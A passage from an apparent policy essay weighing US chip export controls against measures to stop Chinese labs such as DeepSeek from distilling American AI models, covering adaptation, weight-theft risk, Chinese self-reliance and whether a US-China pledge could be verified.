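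Chip controls and measures against distillation also affect each other. Washington can expect more distillation if it restricts only chips, because a laboratory that is short of them has more reason to distil. Asia Times attributes DeepSeek's turn to distillation partly to tighter chip controls. If Washington stops distillation without restricting chips, Chinese companies can use more computing power to produce their own training material. This supports Uren's view that the two policies should go together. He thought Washington's loosening of some chip controls was counterproductive.

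### Will the copying adapt?

Uren expects Chinese laboratories to be "fully committed" to getting round whatever the Americans do, because the technology is so important to them. Their use of several routes and shared subscriptions suggests they have been doing this for some time. Chinese hackers also adapted after 2015. The army pulled back, but the MSS and its contractors carried on.

But a measure can be useful even if it only causes delay. According to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. A two-month delay would be a quarter of that gap. However, Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said in August that China was probably not far behind at the frontier. If he is right, distillation will matter less in future because Chinese developers will have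 less to learn from American models.

If safeguards made distillation useless, anyone who wanted the abilities of an American model would have more reason to steal its weights, which would do far more damage than distillation. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the risk is a reason for AI companies to improve the security of their weights while they crack down on distillation.

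Many people in China argue that American controls will only make their country self-reliant. Fudan expects higher costs and a shortage of good training data at first, then faster innovation as companies have to develop more themselves. Some Americans fear something similar. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek tailored its models to Huawei's chips. Nvidia would lose sales if that happened, but Huang's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong.

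DeepSeek's experience offers some support to both sides of the debate over the controls. It now runs V4 on Huawei's chips, so the controls have helped create a customer for a Chinese alternative. But it could not train the model on those chips, despite strong reasons to try. The East German evidence also suggests that a country that can no longer copy may do more research of its own. So the controls probably give the United States more time now but make China more independent later. That trade is good for the United States if the next few years of AI development matter most, but not if the competition lasts for decades. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips anyway, so the controls add less to its independence than they appear to.

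The last objection, that nobody could verify a pledge, is weaker for distillation than it was for hacking, because an AI company has a record of every request to its model. If China promised to stop distillation through false accounts, American companies could watch for a fall in suspicious traffic. They would then face the same problem FireEye did of telling whether the distillers had stopped or had disguised themselves better, and their records would not show what Chinese officials knew.

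A pledge that is hard to verify could still give American officials regular occasions to complain, as Robert Work said of the 2015 pledge. But it would be harder to turn into an international norm than that pledge, which the G20 soon took up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, but the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.
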